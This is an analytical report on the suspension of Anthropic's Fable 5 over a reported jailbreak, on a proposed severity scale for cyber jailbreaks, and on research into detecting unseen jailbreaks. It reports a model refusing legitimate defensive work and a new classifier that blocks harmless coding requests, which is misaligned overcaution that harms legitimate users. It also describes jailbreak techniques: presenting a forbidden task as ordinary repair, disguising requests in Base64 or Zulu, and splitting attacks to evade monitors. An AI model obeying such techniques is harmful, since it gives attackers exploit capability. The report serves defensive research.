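According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Presenting a forbidden task as a harmless one is among the oldest kinds of jailbreak, so a forecast made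 in 2023 could easily have covered this one.

Moussouris argues that the reported jailbreak was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. One case in Anthropic's account is harder to classify, because the model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. This code may be what Moussouris calls a test script, since one way to test a repair is to attack the repaired program. Defenders need that test, but an attacker could run the same code against an unrepaired program.

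After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block, in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sending stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
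| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Amazon's report seems to have involved every category except the first. Repairing a known flaw is benign, and finding one that other models can also find is low-risk. Writing an exploit is high-risk, although Anthropic described the reported behaviour overall as routine defensive work.

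### How serious it was

On June 13, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

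Anthropic's supporters dispute that the government gave the company a warning. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the government had not mentioned a national security threat before setting the 90-minute deadline. Both accounts could be true if the earlier calls were about a jailbreak and nobody had yet called it a national security threat.

The government had some reason to treat Fable 5 differently from other models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so only those safeguards keep the public from using these abilities. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because none surpassed Mythos's level.

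In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but it doesn't refute Amazon's finding, because a system can resist universal jailbreaks through thousands of hours of testing and still have a narrow gap that someone finds within days.

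Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from using Fable 5 in the cases Amazon reported.

Those cases involved simple flaws, however, so they don't show whether the same approach would have worked on difficult ones, where Fable 5's underlying model is supposed to be better than its rivals. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report. To settle the question, someone would have to try the technique on code with flaws that other models miss.

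Most of the security experts who spoke out took Anthropic's side. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) describes an open letter in which 54 of them argued that the order took tools from defenders without a good reason. According to SC Media, they described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic makes a stronger claim for Mythos 5, which it calls the best there is. Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report, though Moussouris, who also signed, had. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and did not sign, thought the government's reaction suggested that the worry about jailbreaks was real. But he also thought that cutting off access so abruptly would create chaos.

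The two sides also disagreed about what a company has to guarantee. Anthropic said that no provider can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all releases. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic only to fix one known flaw or withdraw the model. Moussouris rejected even that request, arguing that the flaw was the ability to repair code and that any fix would make the model worse for defenders.

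The government does not seem to have held OpenAI to a standard of perfection. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had become publicly available after the government lifted its access restrictions. The same issue reported that the AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in the model within hours. Those jailbreaks were broader than what Amazon had found in Fable 5. But OpenAI had first given the government a preview of the model's capabilities, so officials had more time to judge it.

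### The new classifier

To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

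The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set an unusually wide safety margin for Fable 5, and users had complained about it before the suspension. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports more complaints in the days after July 1, about coding and basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better over the following weeks at separating misuse from legitimate work.

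Even a very accurate classifier would mostly block honest users. If one in 10,000 requests to repair code came from an attacker, a classifier that blocked 99% of those and 1% of the others would block 99 requests from attackers and about 10,000 from everyone else in every million. The real balance could be worse, because an attacker and a defender may send the same request about the same file, and a classifier that reads only the request can't then tell them apart. Anthropic says the two differ in high-risk work by who is asking and with what authorisation, so it hopes to limit such work to users it has checked.

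Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The fix did weaken it, at least in its first version, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false refusals. Whether the behaviour has been fixed depends on what counts as a fix. The technique now almost always fails, but blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit in Anthropic's own tests. The new classifier therefore withholds almost nothing in the cases from the report. Any security benefit comes from harder cases, in which Fable 5 could do something that Opus 4.8 cannot.

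Researchers at CAISI, part of the department that imposed the controls, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier may have done more to end the dispute than to make the model safer.

### What the 18 days measure

Anthropic announced the classifier 18 days after the order. The work may have taken less time, since those 18 days also included negotiations and the government's own tests, or it may have started before the order. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says that Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, whereas the Miami Herald (2026) says Amazon's engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on June 12. If Amazon found the bypass after the public release, the time from discovery to announcement was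 at most 21 days.

The figure is good evidence that a company can train a classifier against one known technique within three weeks. That fits Anthropic's usual aim, set for its Constitutional Classifiers, of responding to new jailbreaks in days to weeks. But the conditions were unusual. The company's best model was earning nothing, Amazon and the government were helping, and the public could not probe the safeguards while engineers changed them. A company that keeps its model on sale has less reason to hurry and must watch for more attackers.

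Accepting more false refusals also made the fix faster, because blocking a whole kind of request is quicker than learning which examples are harmful. Anthropic left much of that learning for later. A fairer measure of response time would end when the classifier stopped the technique without blocking more legitimate work than before.

The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic did not publish results for adaptive attacks on the new classifier. Such an attack might need only a different everyday programming task that leads to the same result.

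### Pliny the Liberator and other claims

Another reported bypass, besides Amazon's, came from a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. Shortly after the June release, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny described using several AI agents together to obtain useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. The evidence was screenshots and what Pliny said were the model's hidden instructions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak.

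The hidden instructions prove little, because Anthropic publishes such instructions itself. The screenshots are harder to judge without the model's replies to the same questions asked plainly and an expert to check the answers.

Anthropic, Axios and CNAS all trace the government's order to Amazon's report, so 0DIN, which makes a scanner for testing models against known jailbreaks, is probably wrong to name Pliny's post as the immediate cause. In its own tests, 0DIN found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and at least 11 for Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so the improvement is probably smaller than these counts suggest. The counts also give the same weight to a jailbreak that unlocks one harmless answer as to one that unlocks a whole class of attacks.

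Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. On July 4, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported that the security researcher Vitto Rivabella claimed to have jailbroken the model again, two days after its return. The article attributes the story to online rumours. Anyone verifying such a claim now also has to check which model answered, because blocked requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8.

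### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic blamed the dispute partly on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. At launch, it had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and they did within days. The prediction did little to prevent the suspension, because the company and the government had not agreed on which jailbreaks would justify withdrawing a model.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale for cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on four axes:

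- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale if each axis works in the same way, because

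log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

is the same as multiplying the four factors. But if any factor in a product is zero, the whole product is zero. The draft follows that logic only for capability gain, where a score of 0 ends the assessment at CJS-0.

Suppose a tester finds a way to make a model write working attacks on several widely used kinds of database software. No other available model can do this, and the results would save expert attackers weeks of work. The technique takes dozens of messages and a lot of practice, and the tester has told only the developer.

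| Axis | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | Several targets, but one kind of task | Moderate |
| Ease of weaponization | Many messages and considerable skill | Low |
| Discoverability | A trusted tester is keeping it secret | 0 |

The total would probably be in the middle of the scale. If the tester then posted the technique online, discoverability would rise from 0 to the maximum, although the technique had not changed. If another company later released a model that wrote the same attacks on request, capability gain would fall to 0, and the finding's overall rating would fall to CJS-0.

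Anthropic illustrates the last step with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been severe, but one that does so now scores nothing because every scanner detects it. The rule is reasonable for one attacker choosing among tools, but it also means a company with weak safeguards can lower the official severity of jailbreaks of other companies' models by releasing a capable model.

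By this standard, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if reviewers accepted Anthropic's comparison with the eight other models. That was already Anthropic's position before it proposed the scale. A government reviewer could object that the first axis should reflect what the technique might enable on harder code, and the scoring would then continue. The scale makes the question more precise, but the two sides could still answer it differently.

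Anthropic published a fuller version of the framework after Fable 5's return, called it an early draft and invited criticism. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the standard severity scores for software flaws, which security teams have used for two decades. Those teams also separately estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, because many severe flaws are never exploited. Anthropic's scale doesn't include a separate estimate of this likelihood, although its criteria for ease and discoverability partly cover it.

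Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need effective channels for outside researchers. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Officials could then test a company's low score themselves, which matters because developers have an interest in rating jailbreaks of their own models as minor.

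## Preparing for attacks that have not been seen yet

The classifier that ended Fable 5's suspension blocked a technique that researchers had already reported. Developers also want to stop attacks that nobody has reported. Whether they can do so depends partly on how quickly attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for jailbreaks from 2023.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

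Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection of prompts, after a lot of relabelling by hand.

The other 3,000 are simulated, because companies keep their real traffic private. Piet and colleagues took 76 prompts from archived copies of JailbreakChat and drew ten a day at random. About half of the draws favoured prompts with many votes, to imitate novices. The rest favoured prompts gaining votes quickly, to imitate people who follow the latest tricks. They then attached a different harmful question to each copy.

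A small language model was trained to detect jailbreaks on the first month of data and then left unchanged. It was allowed to flag 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Next they retrained the detector every week on that week's new requests, using the labels the current version had given them. Over the whole period this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct human labels did no better, so human labelling would not have helped after the first month.

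This worked because the new jailbreaks were similar enough to the old ones for the detector to recognise most of them before it had trained on them. A detector that fails to recognise a new attack labels it harmless and then learns from that mistake. The method also needed a good start and frequent updates. When the researchers labelled only the first week by hand and retrained every two months, the detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks, exactly what it caught with no retraining at all. (For this comparison they allowed 0.3% false positives.)

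The test was easier than the real task. People wrote all the jailbreaks by hand, each attack was a single message, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Most of the data came from only 76 prompts, so the detector was often tested on a prompt from its training data with only the harmful question changed.

Piet and colleagues then tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automated attack that were not in the dataset. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those with suffixes from gradient search and 10% of those from AutoDAN. Retraining had let the detector catch almost all attacks while they changed slowly, but it did not prepare the detector for this abrupt change.

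For such cases the researchers built a second system, active monitoring, which tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When an answer looks harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. The system then combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and flags it if at least five kinds of harmful answer come back. Active monitoring caught 79% of the gradient-search attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks.

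Active monitoring wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless requests, ten times the rate allowed for the retrained detector. It also starts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, and it tends to miss tricks that work for only one request. It is therefore better suited to finding new attacks for analysts to study than to blocking attacks.

### Patching from a few examples

A developer may have very few examples of a new attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well defences can adapt to an attack from a few examples. It used six attack strategies, including PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking and ciphers, and gave each defence one successful example per strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, with different harmful requests.

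The best defence was a prompt classifier retrained on these imitations. It cut attack success more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies and more than 15-fold on variants of the strategies that it had not seen, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier was retrained without the imitations and about 1.3% with them.

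However, the unseen variants closely resembled the examples. For ciphers, the defence learned from one or two simple codes and was then tested on Morse code. The 15-fold figure therefore measures how well a patch covers the rest of a known family, and is not evidence about a new one. Covering the rest of a family is still useful because attackers often respond to a patch by adjusting their existing attacks.

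A fast patch also helps only after somebody notices the attack. Roughly,

harm before the patch ≈ uses per day × days until the patch × harm per use

Peng and colleagues argue that fast patching may not be enough where a single answer can do great harm. It suits cases where each failure is minor, or where the attacker has to keep using the jailbroken model for a long time. A jailbreak can also work for a long time before the laboratory discovers it. Discord users kept one group of jailbreaks off Reddit for 142 days in 2023, so a laboratory that first saw them on Reddit would have been months late even if it retrained its classifier in an afternoon.

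Developers can shorten that delay by looking for prompts unlike anything in the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed why this might be needed. Meta's LlamaGuard blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain English, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests in three disguises, the last of which was Base64.

The researchers' own detector is built on GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. It measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe, and flags distant ones as possible new attacks. It flagged 95.5% of jailbreaks from ten attack types. When the researchers then trained it on the flagged prompts one at a time, it needed a median of two prompts to reach its best blocking rate on a new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard. Attacks in Base64 and Zulu required many more prompts, perhaps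 because such a small model processes them poorly.

These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in a real service. All the harmless prompts in the test were ordinary, so the detector could do well by flagging anything unusual. It might also flag a customer's harmless question in Zulu, and training on that mistake would teach it to block more such questions. Yang and colleagues had also used 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection to teach the detector what unusual prompts look like, so the test attacks may not have been entirely new to it.

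A single strange prompt is weak evidence of a new attack, but a run of them is stronger. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare a stream of attack prompts with every known source, meaning an attack method applied to a particular model. For each prompt and each source they calculate

*p* = (1 + number of stored examples at least as unusual as the prompt) ÷ (1 + number of stored examples)

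With 99 stored examples, a prompt stranger than all of them gets *p* = 0.01. One detector averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only after three consecutive checks in which no known source explains them. It recognised 46% of unseen sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream recognised 65%, but an earlier attack affects its results for longer. Adding either detector to an existing safeguard flagged another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would have succeeded. The method requires attack prompts to be separated from ordinary traffic first, which is a large part of the problem.

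### Training against simulated attacks

A developer could also try to defend against new attacks before anyone invents them. Jailbreaks vary widely in wording, but they all have to move the model from refusing to answering. *Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a defence that simulates this change inside the model without using example attacks.

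One defence starts from the internal activations that a harmful request produces when the model refuses it. It pushes these activations in various directions to imitate a successful jailbreak, then trains a correction that moves them back towards refusal and leaves activations from harmless requests alone. The two steps alternate, so the correction is repeatedly trained on new simulated attacks. In tests on three models and six well-known attack families, the attacks' success rates were mostly below 5%.

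This approach depends on real attacks producing internal changes like the simulated ones, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that a correction derived from one class of jailbreak also weakened others, which suggests a shared mechanism. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) concluded that different attack methods exploit different features of the prompt. Both could be right if those different features lead to a similar internal state. A defence that acts on that state should then work against more new attacks than a detector that looks for the features.

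Attackers may still adapt to the defence, as they did to Circuit Breakers and JBShield, which also worked on internal representations.

Preparing a detector for one kind of attack can make it worse at finding others. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, on four models and twelve attack families. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half harmless and half harmful. Changing the stored examples to improve detection of one family could reduce detection of others. A developer who prepares for the wrong family may therefore waste the effort and lose some existing protection.

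Tehabsim and colleagues also found that the usual tests understate false positives. They set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a clean research dataset, but it flagged between 12% and 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate closer to 5%, but revealed that the detectors missed most attacks in some families despite good average scores.

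### Results on attacks left out of training

The table lists tests of defences against attacks they had not been trained on. The tests use different measures, so the rows show a range of results but can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Attacks left out of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detector retrained weekly (Piet and colleagues) | Gradient search; AutoDAN | Caught 14%; 10% |
| Active monitoring (Piet and colleagues) | Gradient search; AutoDAN | Caught 79%; 51% |
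| LlamaGuard (Yang and colleagues) | Three disguises | Blocked 12% to 50% |
| Stream detectors (Qian and colleagues) | Unseen attack sources | Recognised 46% and 65% |
| Retrained prompt classifier (Peng and colleagues) | New variants of known strategies | Cut attack success by 93.6% |
| Simulated activations (*Steering Beyond the Support*) | Six known families | Attack success mostly below 5% |

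*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a much better result on a related problem, attacks that make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and their detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false positives. This test is hard only if the family left out differs from the others. These attacks all have the same goal, which may make them easier to recognise than jailbreaks, whose goals range from malware to poisons.

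Testing a defense against one new family of attacks is also not enough. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a genetic search got past a guard model in 3% of attempts, while a search led by a language model did so in 19%. The language-model search examined a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Someone who had tested the guard only against the genetic search would have underestimated its failure rate against the other search by a factor of about six.

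### Detecting the search across many queries

An attacker developing a jailbreak usually sends many similar queries, each of which may look harmless on its own. A provider could look for that pattern without knowing what the finished attack will be. It could look for task splitting in the same way.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a group's accumulated suspicion is high enough, a language model checks whether its most suspicious requests, taken together, are part of an attack. About 99% of requests go through with almost no extra delay.

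To test it, the researchers built an attack that spreads a hacking task across many accounts. The weak model in charge solved none of the chosen tasks alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them with the help of stronger agents that were not told the purpose of their work. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate of wrong refusals. The gain is real, but that rate would still mean 14,700 wrongly interrupted conversations in every million harmless ones, and attacks probably make up a much smaller share of a large provider's traffic than they did in the test.

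Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions for two months, with full knowledge of the monitor. They found ways to split an attack between groups, and the researchers changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers kept reusing variants of the same attack after switching accounts.

Six months later, in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the monitor and tested it against two automated searches, PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The only feedback Boundary Point Jailbreaking gets is whether the defence blocked each query. The table gives the share of 35 harmful requests for which each search got past the filter.

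| Attack | Each query judged alone | Similar queries grouped | Grouped, after the attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

The adapted attacks exploited the grouping. One kept its queries from being grouped together, and another misled the model that reviews the groups. Keeping the grouping model secret gave the defender little protection, since the first attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time when the attacker had to guess which model it was.

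A third attack tried to make the defence impractical to keep by causing it to block more harmless queries. Grouping had already raised the share of harmless queries blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. The attacker added another 5.2 percentage points by sending 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic. An attacker who cannot get past such a system may still be able to make its owner turn it off.

The test left out some things that would help a real provider. The defence had no information about accounts, so it could not use payment details or ban anyone. Boundary Point Jailbreaking could use up to 250,000 queries per request, which a provider might notice by other means. Sabolić and colleagues also built the defence from general-purpose models, and they counted an attack as successful whenever the filter let a query through, without checking the answer. They still consider this kind of defence promising.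 It did stop attackers who had not adapted to it, and many real attackers will not have done so.

### Arguments for and against forecasting

The failure of grouping supports the case for forecasting, because similar defences had already failed for image classifiers. In 2019, researchers proposed detecting attacks on these classifiers by looking for similar queries, and in 2022 the idea was extended to compare queries across all users. An adaptive attack broke these defences in 2023. Someone who knew that history could have forecast in May 2026 that Brown and colleagues' monitor would fail too.

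The causes of jailbreaks also seem to last. Attacks using Base64 or Zulu worked on GPT-4 in 2023, and two years later they were the hardest for AdaptiveGuard, a different kind of system, to learn. Attackers prefer to reuse what works. Brown and colleagues' red-teamers repeated attacks even though they knew the monitor checked for repetition, and in 2026 a public jailbreak written for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the next. Defenders who expect small variations on last year's attacks will therefore be right much of the time.

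One objection to forecasting from past attacks is that most of the record comes from papers, and researchers publish attacks that are new and that work. Criminals have no reason to publish and may not need new attacks, so a forecast based on papers could correctly predict what researchers will publish next but not what criminals will do. Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of their dataset because they thought real attackers rarely used them, given the cost and skill required. If they were right, the shift to automation in 2023 happened in research well before it happened in misuse.

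Defences also change what attackers do. Suppose a developer predicts attacks in Hmong and trains the model to refuse harmful requests in that language, so attackers turn to something else. The forecast will look wrong because acting on it helped prevent the attacks it predicted. A forecast that nobody acts on is easier to confirm, so a forecaster's accuracy is a poor measure of how much the forecasts helped.

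Another problem is that even mismatched generalisation, the best theory available, can explain any outcome in hindsight. If an attack in an odd format succeeds, the safety training must have missed that format, and if it fails, either the training covered the format or the model could not read it. The theory can be tested only if somebody measures, before the attack, how well the model understands the format and whether the safety training covers it. Ifebi and colleagues came close by grouping languages according to how much text is available. Developers could do better because they know what is in their safety training.

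These objections are strongest against forecasts of what criminals will do, because almost nobody outside the companies can see the relevant data. They are weaker against forecasts that researchers will break a particular kind of defence, because anyone can check whether those came true.

### A comparison with software flaws

Security teams already use forecasts of attacks on ordinary software. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by FIRST, an international association of security teams, gives each publicly listed software flaw a daily estimate of the probability that somebody will exploit it within the next 30 days. Its model learns from records of past attacks, using clues such as the age of a flaw and whether working attack code is public. Teams with thousands of flaws to repair can start with the ones attackers are most likely to exploit.

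The system does not predict flaws that nobody has found, so an equivalent for jailbreaks would estimate which known attacks people will use next month but would not predict the next attack family. Even that estimate would require, above all, a common list of known attacks and shared records of their use, which do not yet exist for jailbreaks on the same scale. In 2023, votes on JailbreakChat might have given a rough indication of use. Piet and colleagues assumed that votes reflect use, but had no traffic data to check this.

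The forecasts would also be less useful for hosted models than for ordinary software. Thousands of organisations have to install the same software fix separately, so they need to know which fixes are urgent. The owner of a hosted model can block a jailbreak for every user at once, and if a patch takes only days, it may be simpler to patch every serious jailbreak. Companies that run their own copies of open-weight models are more like software users.

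The nearest thing to such a system is the method in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026), which compared how 82 models from 24 providers behave and used the similarities to predict which were vulnerable. It needed about 98% fewer test prompts than a full evaluation, which could save a company that runs many models a lot of testing. Using the method to choose which model to borrow a defence from also worked better than picking one from the same provider. But it predicts only whether attacks would work on a model, and harm also depends on whether anyone attacks it.

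### Predictions and their outcomes

A probability can be scored once the outcome is known. One common measure is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not

Forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecaster needs many scores to show skill, and each forecast needs a deadline.

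The main public predictions about jailbreaks have publication dates, but none of those in the table came with a deadline or a probability.

| Published | Prediction or warning | Outcome | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Carlini and colleagues: better search methods will break text-only models | Confirmed in July 2023 | How long it would take |
| July 2023 | Wei and colleagues: attacks will work where safety training has poor coverage | Confirmed for translated requests in October 2023 | Which languages, and how often |
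| May 2026 | Brown and colleagues: attackers who disguise their work well enough can evade the new monitor | Confirmed for automated search in November 2026 | How much effort it would take |
| June 2026 | Anthropic: people will find narrow jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Confirmed within days | How serious they would be |
| June 2026 | Moussouris: nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour that Amazon reported | Disputed | What counts as a fix |

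Four of the five predictions came true, but this is weaker evidence that attacks can be predicted than it seems. Anthropic's prediction was almost certain to come true. Two of the people who made the June 2023 prediction also worked on the paper that confirmed it, and Brown and colleagues had already seen red-teamers evade earlier versions of their monitor when they made theirs. People are also more likely to remember and cite warnings that came true, so the table probably leaves out failed predictions.

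Developers and government testers could produce better evidence with little extra work, because they already run the tests needed to check such forecasts. Before a release, a company could publish its estimate of the chance that outside experts will find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours of work, then publish the result afterwards. After 20 or 30 releases, comparing the estimates with the results would show whether they were any better than saying 50% each time.
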